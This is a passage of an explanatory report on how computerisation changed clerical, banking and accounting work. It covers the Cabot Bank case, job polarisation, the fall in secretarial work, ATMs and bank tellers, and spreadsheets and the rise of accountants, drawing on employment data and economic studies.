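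The highest figures look too high. According to the calculation, computers changed tasks enough between 1980 and 1998 to raise graduates' share of employment by 3.7 percentage points per decade, but the task changes the researchers observed would have raised it by only 2.5 points. For both figures to be right, other forces would have had to push tasks in the opposite direction. The researchers called the exercise illustrative, partly because it treats computer use as the cause of the task changes, when firms may have decided on both together.

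### One bank, two departments

The same three researchers watched this happen in a large American bank that they called Cabot Bank. For *Upstairs, Downstairs* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002), they conducted 25 interviews over 15 months and observed work in two departments. In 1994 the bank had begun photographing cheques digitally and using software to read the amounts. Employees could now see a cheque on screen without having the paper.

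The downstairs department processed ordinary deposits. Before 1994, a proof machine operator removed the staples from a bundle of cheques, typed in each amount, and checked that the total matched the deposit slip. If it did not, she looked for the mistake. The bank divided this job into four parts:

| Task | Who did it in 1998 | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Removing staples and turning cheques the same way | Cheque preparer | $9.51 |
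| Entering clear amounts | Computer | – |
| Deciphering and entering unclear amounts | Keyer | $10 plus a bonus for speed and accuracy |
| Finding mistakes in deposits | Image balancer | $11.00 |

In the same 1998 dollars, proof machine operators had earned $10.03 in 1988. Most of them became image balancers, which paid more, after 36 hours of classes and two weeks of help from an experienced colleague. The best keyers earned even more, $13.50, but their work depended on there being cheques the software couldn't read. By 1999 the software could read about 57 percent of the cheques, and as it improved, the bank needed fewer keyers for each million cheques.

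Upstairs, clerks handled the roughly 3 percent of cheques that needed individual attention. Each clerk dealt with one kind of problem, such as overdrafts, requests to stop a payment, or doubtful signatures. Three clerks might work on the same cheque, and each had to find it in a large box. One manager recalled that people did the work without thinking.

The vice-president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs". Managers asked the clerks what annoyed them about their work, and the clerks said that one person should deal with all the problems on a customer's account. The bank gave them 80 hours of retraining and reorganised the department this way. The number of clerks needed to handle 65,000 problem cheques a day fell from 650 to 530 before the new technology was in use, and then to 470 once clerks no longer had to search for paper. Reorganisation therefore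 accounted for two-thirds of the reduction.

The theory explains which tasks the computers took over in both departments: entering legible amounts and moving information from one desk to another. It does not explain how managers would combine the tasks that were left. Digital images made it easy to pass a cheque between workers, which favoured specialised jobs downstairs. Upstairs, the problems on an account were often connected, so it made sense for one person to handle them all. But this was not inevitable, since some other banks adopted the same technology and kept their narrow jobs.

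Average pay upstairs was $13.50 an hour in 1998, compared with an earlier figure of $10.64. The comparison probably exaggerates the increase, because the higher figure covers the whole department, while the journal article gives the lower one only for clerks in the less senior grades, who were 80 percent of the staff. Managers had also begun to recruit college graduates, so some of the increase reflects different people doing the work. The journal article dates the lower figure to 1993, but the Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a shorter account by the same researchers, dates it to 1988.

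The bank laid off nobody in either department. Downstairs, the number of cheques nearly tripled between 1988 and 1998, and staff rose from 67 to 148 even though each cheque took less labour. Upstairs, about 30 percent of the clerks left each year, so the bank could shrink the department without layoffs. Nearly all of the 180 positions it eliminated there had belonged to people with only a high school education.

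### Job polarisation in Europe and the United States

Routine tasks are most common in occupations with middling pay, such as office clerks and machine operators. Nonroutine tasks are common in well-paid professional and managerial jobs and in low-paid ones such as cleaning and care work. If computers replace routine work, employment should grow at the top and bottom of the pay scale and shrink in the middle, a pattern economists call job polarisation.

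Goos and Manning (2007), in *Lousy and Lovely Jobs*, found that employment in Britain shifted from middle-paid jobs to the best-paid and worst-paid ones from the 1970s to the 1990s. Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014), in *Explaining Job Polarization*, found the same shift across 16 western European countries between 1993 and 2010. Middle-paid occupations' share of employment fell by about nine percentage points, while the share of the best-paid rose by nearly six and that of the worst-paid by nearly four.

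*The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (Autor and Dorn, 2013) reports that service occupations such as cleaning, food preparation and home care grew from about 10 percent of US hours worked in 1980 to 13 percent in 2005. These jobs grew most in places that had started with a lot of routine work, which is stronger evidence of a link to computers than the national totals are.

The routine-task theory can explain why low-paid jobs grew, but the theory that technology simply favours educated workers can't. It is not the only possible explanation, because companies also moved routine work abroad, and richer or older populations may buy more care and restaurant meals. Goos, Manning and Salomons estimated that offshoring mattered much less than the replacement of routine tasks. The two are hard to separate, however, because written rules make a task easier both to computerise and to send to another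 country. Once Cabot Bank's keyers worked from images, for example, they no longer needed to be in the same building as the cheques.

### Fewer routine jobs, but not always lower pay

Wages often rose in routine occupations even as employment there fell, whereas in the model, pay for routine work falls when employers want fewer people to do it. In Britain, the gap between middling and low pay widened while middling jobs were disappearing. Similarly, Krueger found that across 485 American occupations, pay rose faster between 1984 and 1989 where computer use grew faster. The share of secretaries using computers rose by 31 percentage points, which by his estimate implies about 3 log points of additional pay growth.

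Average pay in an occupation can rise without anyone getting a raise, which may be part of the answer. Suppose an office has five clerks who enter data for $10 an hour and five who resolve customers' complaints for $14. If software replaces four of the data-entry clerks, average pay rises from $12 to $13.33 because the average no longer includes those four. The remaining clerks earn what they did before.

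But some clerks did get higher pay, including many who stayed upstairs at Cabot Bank and moved up a grade after their training. The theory predicts a lower price for routine tasks, whereas wage statistics record pay for whole occupations, which usually include nonroutine tasks too. When a computer takes over the routine part of a job, the rest may be worth more per hour, and fewer people may be able to do it. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that pay rises when automation removes an occupation's easier tasks and falls when it removes the harder ones.

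## Secretaries, typists and other office staff since the personal computer

In the 1970s, a manager who wanted to send a memo usually dictated it. A secretary took it down in shorthand, typed it, made copies, distributed them and filed one (Manthorpe, *The case of the disappearing secretary*). If the manager changed a sentence, the secretary often had to retype the page.

### How managers came to do their own typing

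Word processors stored text, so a typist could correct a page without retyping the whole page. The first ones were little more than typewriters with screens. Typists still did the typing, but they worked faster.

Desktop computers gave managers the same software. Clumsy typists could now fix mistakes as they went, and email later removed the need to copy and deliver memos. Some managers may have been reluctant to type because they thought of it as women's work. That association broke down when desktop computers arrived, according to The Irish Times' *Memo to AI* (2026).

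Employers did not necessarily save much when managers typed their own letters. Suppose a manager costs $40 an hour and a secretary $16. Dictating and signing a letter takes the manager six minutes, and typing it takes the secretary 20, so the letter costs $9.33. If the manager can type and send it in 12 minutes, it costs $8. The employer saves only 14 percent, although the secretary no longer does any of the work. If the manager needs more than 14 minutes, the letter costs more than before. This is close to what Restrepo calls a so-so technology, which replaces workers but saves little.

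Manthorpe points out that office workers now also arrange their own meetings, book their own travel and file their own receipts. Occupational statistics don't include this work, because a manager who spends the morning typing still counts as a manager. The number of secretaries has therefore probably fallen by more than the amount of secretarial work.

Secretaries who stayed did less typing and more organising. In a 1996 report that Manthorpe quotes, the British Institute for Employment Studies found that employers had come to expect better and more accurate documents. Secretaries increasingly worked for a whole team instead of one manager. Many younger secretaries welcomed the change because they disliked being subservient, but others struggled with several people competing for their time. Managers also lowered some standards, and often made do with a few bullet points when they had no secretary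 to record a meeting in shorthand.

Some administrative work moved to jobs with other titles, in fields such as human resources and compliance, so part of the fall in secretarial jobs may be a change of job title. Manthorpe gives no figures for how much work moved.

### Office employment since 1950

The US statistical group "office and administrative support" includes secretaries, typists, bookkeeping clerks, tellers and other clerks. Its share of employment grew from less than 12 percent in 1950 to about 17 percent in 1980, but had fallen back to its 1950s level by 2019, according to NBER's *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022).

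Office workers' share of employment, 17 percent in 1980, began to fall as personal computers reached offices. Between 1984 and 1989, the proportion of secretaries using a computer at work rose from 46 percent to 77 percent. The 1980 share amounted to roughly 16.5 million people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) projects a loss of 752,100 office support jobs by 2035, a fall of 4.0 percent, which implies that there were about 18.8 million such jobs in 2025, or 11 percent of the total. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the later one counts a person with two jobs twice, but office employment has mostly grown more slowly than the rest of the economy rather than shrunk.

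Some office occupations shrank. About 3.5 million Americans were secretaries or administrative assistants in 2004, nearly 97 percent of them women, according to the Associated Press's *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce* (2026). By 2024 there were 2.1 million. The number of typists and word processor operators fell from about 250,000 around 2000 to 40,400 in 2025. The 2025 figure is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* (August 2026).

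| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected jobs in 2035 | Change | Median annual pay in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 2,600,000 | 2,443,700 | −6.0% | $45,010 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants, except legal, medical and executive | 1,889,800 | 1,775,700 | −6.0% | $47,540 |
| Data entry keyers | 131,800 | 98,200 | −25.5% | $41,340 |
| Word processors and typists | 40,400 | 26,500 | −34.4% | $49,280 |
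| All US occupations | 170,280,800 | 176,198,500 | +3.5% | $50,980 |

Medical secretaries are an exception. In its previous projections, the Bureau expected their jobs to grow 4 percent by 2034 because healthcare is growing, even though they can use much the same software as other secretaries.

These projections mostly extend past trends. The Bureau assumes that technology will improve about as fast as it has in the past, and it adjusts for new technologies such as AI only where it finds convincing evidence. It warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster than that.

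Rattner (2026) counts 2.8 million fewer jobs for typists, data entry keyers, file clerks and secretaries since 1990, and nearly 4 million more in computer occupations. These totals do not show whether any of the office workers moved into computer jobs.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

Bank tellers are a popular example of workers who kept their jobs despite automation. Cash machines took over two of their most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits. Yet between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000 while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015).

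Bessen (2015) argues in *Toil and Technology* that cash machines increased demand for tellers by making branches cheaper to run. The Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox* quotes him as saying that an average urban branch needed about 21 tellers before cash machines and about 13 with them. Banks responded by opening more branches, an example of the productivity effect.

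The numbers do not quite support this explanation. *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) reports that the number of urban branches rose by a little over 40 percent between 1988 and 2004. A hypothetical bank with 100 urban branches and 21 tellers in each employs 2,100 tellers. If it expands to 140 branches with 13 tellers in each, it employs 1,820, or 13 percent fewer. It would need about 162 branches of that size to keep all 2,100 tellers. Either teller jobs grew outside the cities, or some of these estimates are wrong.

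Deregulation in the same period also allowed banks to open more branches, so cash machines were not the only reason for the new ones. If deregulation alone had led the hypothetical bank to open its 40 extra branches, the bank would have employed 2,940 tellers without cash machines, so the machines would have reduced the number of teller jobs by 1,120. The steady number of tellers shows that growth roughly made up for displacement, but not that cash machines created teller jobs.

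The number of tellers later fell sharply. The table combines figures from Econlife, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the University of Michigan Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine*, so small differences between years mean little.

| Year | Bank tellers in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Just under 300,000 |
| 1985 | 500,000 |
| 2002 | 527,000 |
| 2010 | About 600,000 |
| 2025 | 339,200 |
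| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 |

Oks attributes the later decline to mobile banking. A cash machine does part of a branch's work, so it can make branches cheaper to run and more numerous. A customer who banks by phone app has much less reason to visit a branch, however cheap it is to run. This is a convincing account of why the two technologies had different effects, although bank mergers and the 2008 financial crisis could also have closed branches. The effect of automation on tellers would therefore have looked much better in 2010 than in 2025.

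### Which forecasts of the mid-1980s were right

The National Research Council's panel made the most accurate forecast, expecting clerical jobs to grow more slowly but not to fall sharply. There are probably still more office support jobs than there were in 1980.

Even the panel was too optimistic about the long run. In its "most plausible worst case", clerical work's share of employment would have fallen by a little under 1 percent of its value each year until 1995. Office and administrative support fell from about 17 percent of employment in 1980 to just below 13 percent in 2015, an average decline of about 0.8 percent a year, and its share has continued to fall. The panel used a broader definition of clerical work, so the comparison is rough, but the average decline over those 35 years was close to its worst case.

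The Bureau of Labor Statistics wrongly expected clerical jobs to grow about as fast as other jobs. Hunt and Hunt were right to doubt that clerical employment as a whole would collapse. They also found it reassuring that clerks worked in every industry, but this did not protect secretaries, who lost 40 percent of their jobs in the 20 years after 2004.

The pessimists were wrong about total employment but may have been nearly right about how much labour machines could save. The average urban branch went from 21 tellers to 13, a drop of 38 percent. David Roessner and colleagues thought automation could displace 40 percent of bank and insurance clerks by 2000, but they left out the growth in branches. Tellers are only one of the occupations they considered, though, and comparable figures for insurance clerks might look quite different.

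The timing was also hard to predict. A 1986 National Academies report, which Manthorpe quotes, concluded that computers had displaced few secretaries and probably would not displace many in future, because their work was so varied and depended so much on personal relationships. This probably seemed correct for years. Manthorpe notes that demand for administrative work rose during the 1990s boom, and that computers began to shrink the wider administrative workforce only later.

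### What employers wanted from office staff

National totals cannot show how much of the decline software caused. In *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, Dillender and Forsythe (2022) looked for software's effects in online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. The detailed figures below come from an earlier version, Dillender and Forsythe (2019), which has the same main results.

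Dillender and Forsythe used a list of 821 technology names to count the technologies, such as spreadsheet or word-processing software, mentioned in each of about 15.5 million advertisements for office support jobs. An advertisement that mentioned one more technology was about 6 percentage points more likely to state an education requirement and 7 points more likely to ask for experience. It also listed 49 percent more accounting and finance tasks, 36 percent more research tasks and 28 percent more legal tasks. Dillender and Forsythe conclude that employers were giving support staff some of the work of accountants and paralegals.

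Employers kept asking for the old tasks. Advertisements that mentioned more technology also listed 31 percent more basic administrative tasks, such as typing and copying. This could mean that the jobs had become broader. The length of the advertisements could explain part of the increase, since longer ones mention more of everything, but not all of it, because the same advertisements listed fewer sales and physical tasks.

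A stricter comparison uses repeated advertisements for the same job title at the same employer in the same area. Those that mentioned one more technology were still about 7 percentage points more likely to state an education requirement. But among those that stated one, the share requiring a college degree rose by only 0.3 points for each additional technology, compared with 3.8 points across all advertisements. Most of the link between software and degrees therefore comes from differences between employers and jobs, not from employers raising the requirements of a particular job.

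It is also unclear whether the technology or the higher education requirements came first. Employers that had asked for no technology in 2007 and 2010 raised their education requirements most in the year they first asked for some, but they had already begun to raise them before that. Having better-educated applicants may have encouraged some firms to adopt the software.

### Gains in the office and losses outside it

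The advertisements did not include pay, so Dillender and Forsythe used census survey data for commuting zones. They measured how many technologies the average office support advertisement mentioned in each zone, and compared zones where this number grew quickly with zones where it grew slowly.

Employers may buy software when business is good or when graduates are easy to hire. So, as in the studies of machine tools and robots, the researchers predicted each zone's use of technology from its mix of industries in 2000 and from advertisements in the rest of the country. For example, employers everywhere were adding technologies to advertisements for administrative assistants faster than to those for tellers or stock clerks. The researchers would therefore predict a larger increase in technology use in a zone whose industries employed many administrative assistants, whatever was happening to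 its own economy.

The table shows the estimated effects of a rise of one standard deviation, a measure of how much zones differed from each other in 2007. Where there are two figures, one is based on the industry mix of 2000 and the other on that of 1970.

| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Office support's share of employment | −0.9 to −1.0 percentage points |
| Graduates' share of office support jobs | +2.5 to +2.8 percentage points |
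| Pay of graduates in office support | +3.4% to +3.8% |
| Pay of non-graduates in office support | Slightly negative, but consistent with zero |
| Pay of graduates in other jobs | −1.0% to −2.3% |
| Pay of non-graduates in other jobs | About −4% |
| Share of people aged 15 to 65 in work | About +1 percentage point |

The fall in office support's share of employment amounts to about 7 percent of its jobs. The clear pay gain went to graduates in these jobs. Office support accounted for about 13 percent of employment, and 15 percent of its workers had degrees, so these graduates were about 2 percent of all workers. The losses were among the far larger number of people who worked outside office support.

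Dillender and Forsythe suggest two reasons for those losses. People who would have found office jobs had to compete for other work, especially in occupations such as care and food service that employ mostly women without degrees. Pay there fell by about 6 percent. Office staff also took over tasks from better-paid occupations, which may have reduced demand for people in business and legal jobs.

Overall employment rose, but almost all of the increase was among women with degrees, whose employment rate rose by 2.2 percentage points. Their pay did not clearly change. Women without degrees had no net gain in jobs, and their pay fell by about 5 percent. Pay also fell by about 3 percent for men without degrees and about 2 percent for men with degrees.

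Average pay across the whole working-age population, including people without jobs, rose by 1 or 2 percent, though this estimate is only marginally significant. NBER's summary describes a modest positive effect on wages and employment overall, but does not mention the pay losses outside office support. Whether the software was a net loss for labour depends on the measure used. It reduced jobs in the affected occupations and pay for several groups, but increased total employment.

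The researchers also argue that the software mainly made office staff more productive rather than replacing them. Their evidence is that office staff's pay rose by 3 to 5 percent relative to other workers' pay. But average pay in office support did not clearly rise, and much of the relative gain came from the fall in pay elsewhere, so the gain is weaker evidence that office workers had become more valuable.

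The results depend heavily on large cities. When Dillender and Forsythe left out the largest tenth of commuting zones, their predictions no longer tracked actual technology use, so the method stopped working. The period also includes the Great Recession and the recovery, and cities with many insurers and banks may have recovered differently for reasons unrelated to office software. A strong recovery in a few large cities could have produced the gain in total employment. The loss of office jobs is easier to believe, because it matches the long national decline and what employers were asking for.

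### Why expensive cities lost more clerical jobs

Between 1980 and 2015, clerical and sales jobs' share of employment fell by 6.5 percentage points in the most expensive third of US metropolitan areas and by 2.3 points in the cheapest third, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Technology Adoption and the Changing Role and Background of Clerical Workers*. In 1980, administrative assistants made up a much larger share of employment in New York than in rural areas and small towns, but most of that difference had disappeared by 2005.

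Eeckhout, Hedtrich and Pinheiro (2021), in *IT and Urban Polarization*, explain this by the price of housing. Software costs about the same everywhere, but an employer in an expensive city has to pay clerks enough to live there. Suppose a program costs $25,000 a year and does half a clerk's work. If a clerk costs $60,000 in New York, the program saves $30,000 of labour and is worth buying. If a clerk costs $40,000 in Billings, Montana, it saves only $20,000, so the employer keeps the clerk.

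To test this, the researchers used data on technology budgets at more than 200,000 workplaces in 2015. Where local prices had been 21 percent higher in 1980, budgets per worker were 3.7 percent higher. The difference was 2.2 percent among workplaces of the same firm, so expensive cities' attraction for firms that spend heavily on technology cannot fully explain the gap. These differences are small, and data for a single year cannot show whether spending rose before clerical jobs disappeared.

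Eeckhout and colleagues then built a model in which people choose where to live and firms choose how much technology to buy. They estimated that the elasticity of substitution between technology and routine office work is 2.5, so when technology becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to clerks, firms use 2.5 percent more of it relative to clerks. The figure for scientists, engineers and similar workers is 0.87. As technology gets cheaper, a group's share of what firms spend on that group and technology together falls if the elasticity is above one, as it is for clerks, and rises if it is below one.

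The price of information technology fell by 65 percent between 1990 and 2015. *IT investment and the earnings distribution* (American Economic Association, 2026) estimates, in the published version of its model, that this explains about 30 percent of the difference between expensive and cheap cities in the decline of routine office jobs. Most of the difference must have other causes. A New York bank would produce a similar pattern if it moved its clerks to a cheaper city or sent their work abroad. Cities with more jobs that could go abroad did not lose noticeably more routine office work, but the study could measure only which jobs could move, not which ones did.

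Pay for routine office work also fell more in expensive cities. Between 1990 and 2015, it fell 2.6 percent after inflation in an average city and 5.1 percent where local prices were 21 percent above average. Pay fell even though the workers had become better educated. The share of administrative assistants with a four-year degree rose from 9.5 percent in 1980 to 31.5 percent in 2015 in New York, and from 6 percent to 17.5 percent outside metropolitan areas.

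The same researchers have drawn different conclusions about where clerks are now most at risk. In 2025, they wrote for the Cleveland Fed that further falls in software prices might do more harm in cheaper places, where clerks still did more of the routine work. In 2026, Hedtrich said that the effects of AI should be especially strong in expensive cities, where employers save most by replacing people. The 2025 prediction depends on the broader jobs of big-city clerks remaining hard to automate, which is much less certain with AI than it was with the office software of 2015.

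## Bookkeepers and accountants since the spreadsheet

Until 1979, a spreadsheet was a sheet of paper on which an accountant set out a business's income and costs in rows and columns. The totals from several sheets often fed into a larger one, according to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*. Anyone who altered a figure had to rub out and recalculate every number that depended on it. Allen Sneider, an accountant in Boston in the 1970s, told Goldstein in *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business* that this was tedious and that one small change could take a whole day.

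Suppose a shop's budget has a row for each cost and a column for each month, and the rent goes up from July. The accountant has to correct six monthly rents, six monthly cost totals and six monthly profits, as well as the annual figures for rent, costs and profit. That makes 21 numbers, not counting any on other sheets that depend on them.

In 1978 Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, watched a lecturer recalculate figures by hand on a blackboard and thought a computer should do it. He and Bob Frankston wrote VisiCalc for the Apple II, an early personal computer, and it went on sale in October 1979. When the user changed a figure, the program immediately recalculated everything that depended on it.

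### Cheap answers to "what if?"

Before VisiCalc, accountants could work out what would happen if a firm hired more people or charged less. But if each calculation took a day, comparing four prices at five staffing levels would take 20 working days. With VisiCalc, clients could ask for all 20 combinations. Goldstein reports that software replaced many bookkeepers and accounting clerks, but accountants became more valuable because they could answer such questions.

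This is the productivity effect, and it has to be very large to preserve jobs. If each version takes a twentieth of the time, accountants spend more hours on this work only if clients want more than 20 times as many versions. Demand could grow that much for questions that few clients could afford to have answered before. Such growth is much less likely in bookkeeping, because a shop with 300 sales a day has only 300 sales to record, however cheap recording becomes.

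Other occupations also gained work. Bankers used spreadsheets to compare possible mergers, and a casino used one to decide where to put its slot machines. Comparing clerks with accountants therefore leaves out some of the jobs that spreadsheets helped create.

### 400,000 fewer clerks and 600,000 more accountants

According to the BBC article, the United States has 400,000 fewer accounting clerks than in 1980 and 600,000 more accountants. The article attributes both figures to Planet Money, an American podcast, but does not name the underlying statistics. *Episode 606* of that podcast (Kestenbaum and Goldstein, 2015) covers the history of the spreadsheet, but neither its published summary nor Goldstein's shorter radio report contains job numbers.

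Similar claims appear in writing about automation in general. The Atlanta Fed's *Opportunity Occupations and the Future of Work* (2020) cites the growth of accounting and analyst jobs as an example of how automation can benefit workers. Evans points out in *Predicting AI job exposure* that the number of accountants kept rising through a century of calculating machines, mainframes and spreadsheets.

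Official statistics roughly support the figure for clerks. The table uses census data on clerks from Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*. It gives two different counts of accountants. The first combines *U.S. Employment Projection Data for the year 2022*, a copy of Bureau of Labor Statistics data, with the Bureau's own *Accountants and Auditors*. The second uses survey data from Data USA's *Accountants & auditors*.

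| Occupation and type of count | Earlier number | Later number | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks, census data | 1,620,000 (1980) | 1,110,000 (2018) | −31% |
| Accountants and auditors, Bureau's job count | 1,275,400 (2012) | 1,579,800 (2024) | +24% |
| Accountants and auditors, survey data | 1,927,085 (2014) | 1,714,965 (2024) | −11% |

The number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell by about 510,000 in 38 years, so a loss of 400,000 by the mid-2010s is believable. That result depends on counting them the same way in both years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists 1,532,400 jobs in 2025. Subtracting that from the 1980 census figure would give a loss of less than 90,000, but the Bureau counts jobs rather than people and may define the occupation more broadly.

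The figure for accountants is harder to check, because one of the two recent counts shows the number rising and the other does not. Perhaps some people call themselves accountants in surveys while their employers list them as bookkeepers or financial managers. Software could make this more common. If a firm gives a bookkeeper more analysis to do and changes her title to accountant, the statistics show one fewer bookkeeper and one more accountant, although nobody has changed jobs.

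An increase of 600,000 accountants could mean that the occupation grew more slowly than the economy or much faster, depending on how many accountants there were in 1980. Total US employment grew by half or more over the same period. If the 600,000 came from data like the survey count, there were about 1.3 million accountants in 1980, and their number grew by about 45 percent. If it came from data like the Bureau's, there were about 700,000, and their number nearly doubled.

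Neither figure shows that spreadsheets were the cause. Companies had been computerising payroll and billing since the 1950s, and specialised accounting programs existed before VisiCalc. The Bureau expects globalisation, economic growth and complicated tax rules to increase demand for accountants, and all three could have done so in earlier decades too.

The figures also don't show whether the displaced clerks became accountants. The Bureau notes that some bookkeeping clerks do, with experience and more education. But accountants typically need a bachelor's degree, whereas clerks typically need only some college education, so a clerk who lost her job in 1985 might have needed several more years of study. Nearly all of the 600,000 new accountants could have been young graduates.

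### Current jobs and projections

Bookkeeping clerks have the fifth-largest projected job loss of any US occupation between 2025 and 2035. The figures below are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Apart from pay, the figures for accountants cover 2024 to 2034.

| Occupation | Current jobs | Projected jobs | Change | Median annual pay in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 | 1,446,800 | −5.6% | $50,670 |
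| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 159,600 | 134,300 | −15.9% | $58,260 |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,579,800 | 1,652,600 | +4.6% | $83,680 |

The Bureau expects that software will let fewer clerks do the same amount of bookkeeping, and that the remaining clerks will spend more time on analysis and advice. It projects an average loss of about 8,600 bookkeeping jobs a year, but also 144,100 openings a year to replace people who retire or change occupation. At that rate, employers could make nearly all of the cuts by leaving some vacancies unfilled.

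### Why automation can make an occupation easier or harder to enter

Computers took over many of the routine tasks of accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Between 1980 and 2018, accounting clerks became fewer and better paid, while inventory clerks became more numerous and worse paid. Autor and Thompson argue that the outcomes differed because of the tasks that people still had to do.

They use "expertise" to mean the specialised ability that a task requires. Expertise raises pay and keeps people who lack it out of the occupation. Their model assumes that anyone who can do a hard task can also do every easier one, and that each worker has to do all the tasks in their occupation that machines don't do. For example, an engineer has to file her own travel receipts because only she knows what each expense was for.

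The model places tasks that need expertise on a scale from 0 to 1, and machines can do all of them up to some point. Every occupation also has tasks that anyone can do but machines cannot, such as greeting customers. If h is an occupation's hardest task and m is the point that machines have reached, the share of the occupation's tasks that machines do is

share = (the smaller of h and m) / (h + θ(1 − h))

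where θ sets how much work there is that anyone can do. Autor and Thompson use a value of 1.5 in their illustrations. The table applies the formula to two occupations as machines advance from 0.39 to 0.41.

| | Hardest task is 0.4 | Hardest task is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that machines do | Rises from 30% to 31% | Rises from 35% to 37% |
| Expertise that workers need | Falls from 0.4 to none | Stays at 0.8 |
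| Pay | Drops suddenly | Rises a little |
| Number of workers | Jumps | Stays the same |

In the first occupation, machines have taken over the last task that needed expertise. Anyone can now do the job, so more people enter it and pay falls. In the second, machines do more of the easier work and each worker produces more, but no more people are qualified to do the job. Measures of exposure that count only the share of tasks at risk would rate the second occupation as more exposed, because machines do more of its work, even though pay falls in the first.

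In this model, automation always raises total output but never benefits everyone. The model takes each person's expertise as fixed, so nobody retrains. It also assumes that the elasticity of demand for each occupation's work is above one.

### Measuring expertise from word frequencies

To test the model, Autor and Thompson needed to measure the expertise required by thousands of job tasks without judging each one themselves. They reasoned that specialists invent words for things they often discuss and other people rarely do. Economists, for example, can use "elasticity" with each other but would have to explain it to most other people. Expert words should therefore be rare in ordinary writing and appear mostly in one subject. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in writing about many subjects, so it is a weaker sign of expertise.

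They took word frequencies from a guide for teachers, which covers 140,000 words in 60,000 samples of text. Each word has a score of

10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

where U is roughly how often it appears per million words, with a reduction if it appears in only a few subjects. "Luminance", at about 0.1 per million, scores 30.5, and "color" scores 61.0. Autor and Thompson subtracted these scores from 100, so that rarer words score higher. They averaged the words in each task and then the tasks in each occupation. They also limited the scores of some words using a list of 3,000 that fourth-graders know, because words like "mop" are rare in print but hardly expert.

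The resulting scores predict pay. In 2018, occupations with expertise one standard deviation higher paid 31 log points more. Among occupations with the same proportion of graduates, the difference was 17 log points. But individual scores can be badly wrong. Dental assistants score well above computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much. Managers score too low because their official job descriptions are full of vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". Comparing an occupation's score with its earlier score should remove some of these errors, as long as the style of its job description has not changed.

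### Tasks that disappeared and tasks that arrived

Autor and Thompson compared tasks in the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with those listed in 2018 in O*NET, the government database that replaced it. The two sources rarely describe a task in the same words, so the researchers used an OpenAI language model to convert each description into a list of 1,536 numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings had similar numbers. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match in 1977. They chose how close a match had to be after checking 600 proposed matches by hand.

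File clerks lost 13 percent of their 1977 tasks, including operating a keypunch. The lost tasks had an average expertise score of −1.55, compared with 0.22 for all the occupation's tasks in 1977. Losing them raised the occupation's score by 0.13 × (0.22 + 1.55), or 0.23 standard deviations. New tasks, including entering data into computer systems, made up 5 percent of the 2018 list. Their average score was very low and reduced the occupation's score by 0.28, so the net change was close to zero.

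A weakness of this method is that it measures changes in job descriptions, and some of those changes come from new equipment while the work stays much the same. For example, punching data into cards and typing data into a computer count as different tasks, although a clerk might see the second as a modern version of the first.

### Results for 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson compared changes in pay and employment across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. The table shows the estimated effects over a decade, after allowing for differences between 12 broad groups of occupations. The margins of error are calculated from their reported standard errors.

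| Change in an occupation's tasks | Pay, in log points (95 percent margin of error) | Employment, in log points (95 percent margin of error) |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8 (+0.8 to +2.7) | −5.1 (−9.0 to −1.2) |
| Number of tasks grows by 10 percent | +3.3 (+0.9 to +5.7) | +14 (+4 to +25) |

Higher expertise was associated with higher pay and fewer jobs, as the model predicts. Having more tasks was associated with higher pay and more jobs. Pay rose whether an occupation's expertise increased because it lost easy tasks or because it gained hard ones. The link between expertise and fewer jobs comes mostly from lost tasks, and the estimate for added tasks is too imprecise to show much. Changes in expertise explain only about 4 percent of the variation in pay growth that remains after accounting for the other factors, so they are a small part of what happened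 to most occupations.

These comparisons cannot show which change came first. If an occupation was growing more valuable for some other reason, its pay might have risen and its tasks become harder as a result. Autor and Thompson therefore calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had simply lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Where this predicted an increase of one standard deviation, pay grew by about 5 log points more per decade. This could explain why pay often rose in routine occupations even as they shrank. The result is not proof, because occupations whose nonroutine tasks need a lot of expertise probably employ more graduates, whose pay was rising for other reasons.

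The test's results for employment are much weaker. Across 300 occupations, a predicted rise in expertise had no clear effect on the number of jobs. A strong negative effect appears only when the researchers leave out four occupations that shrank dramatically: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and lathe and milling machine operators. They exclude these because the model assumes every occupation has some tasks that machines cannot do. But these are some of the clearest cases of automation, so the theory describes only occupations that partly survive automation. The test also leaves out typists and bank tellers, because all their 1977 tasks were routine.

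### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Computers mostly took over the easier parts of an accounting clerk's job, such as basic bookkeeping, but they took over the parts of an inventory clerk's job that had required more training than the rest.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that computers could take over | Recording transactions, reconciling bank statements | Computing prices, compiling inventories, checking stock against specifications |
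| Tasks that remained | Solving problems, making decisions | Counting, stocking and weighing goods |
| Workers in 1980 | 1,620,000 | 538,000 |
| Workers in 2018 | 1,110,000 (−31%) | 1,480,000 (+175%) |
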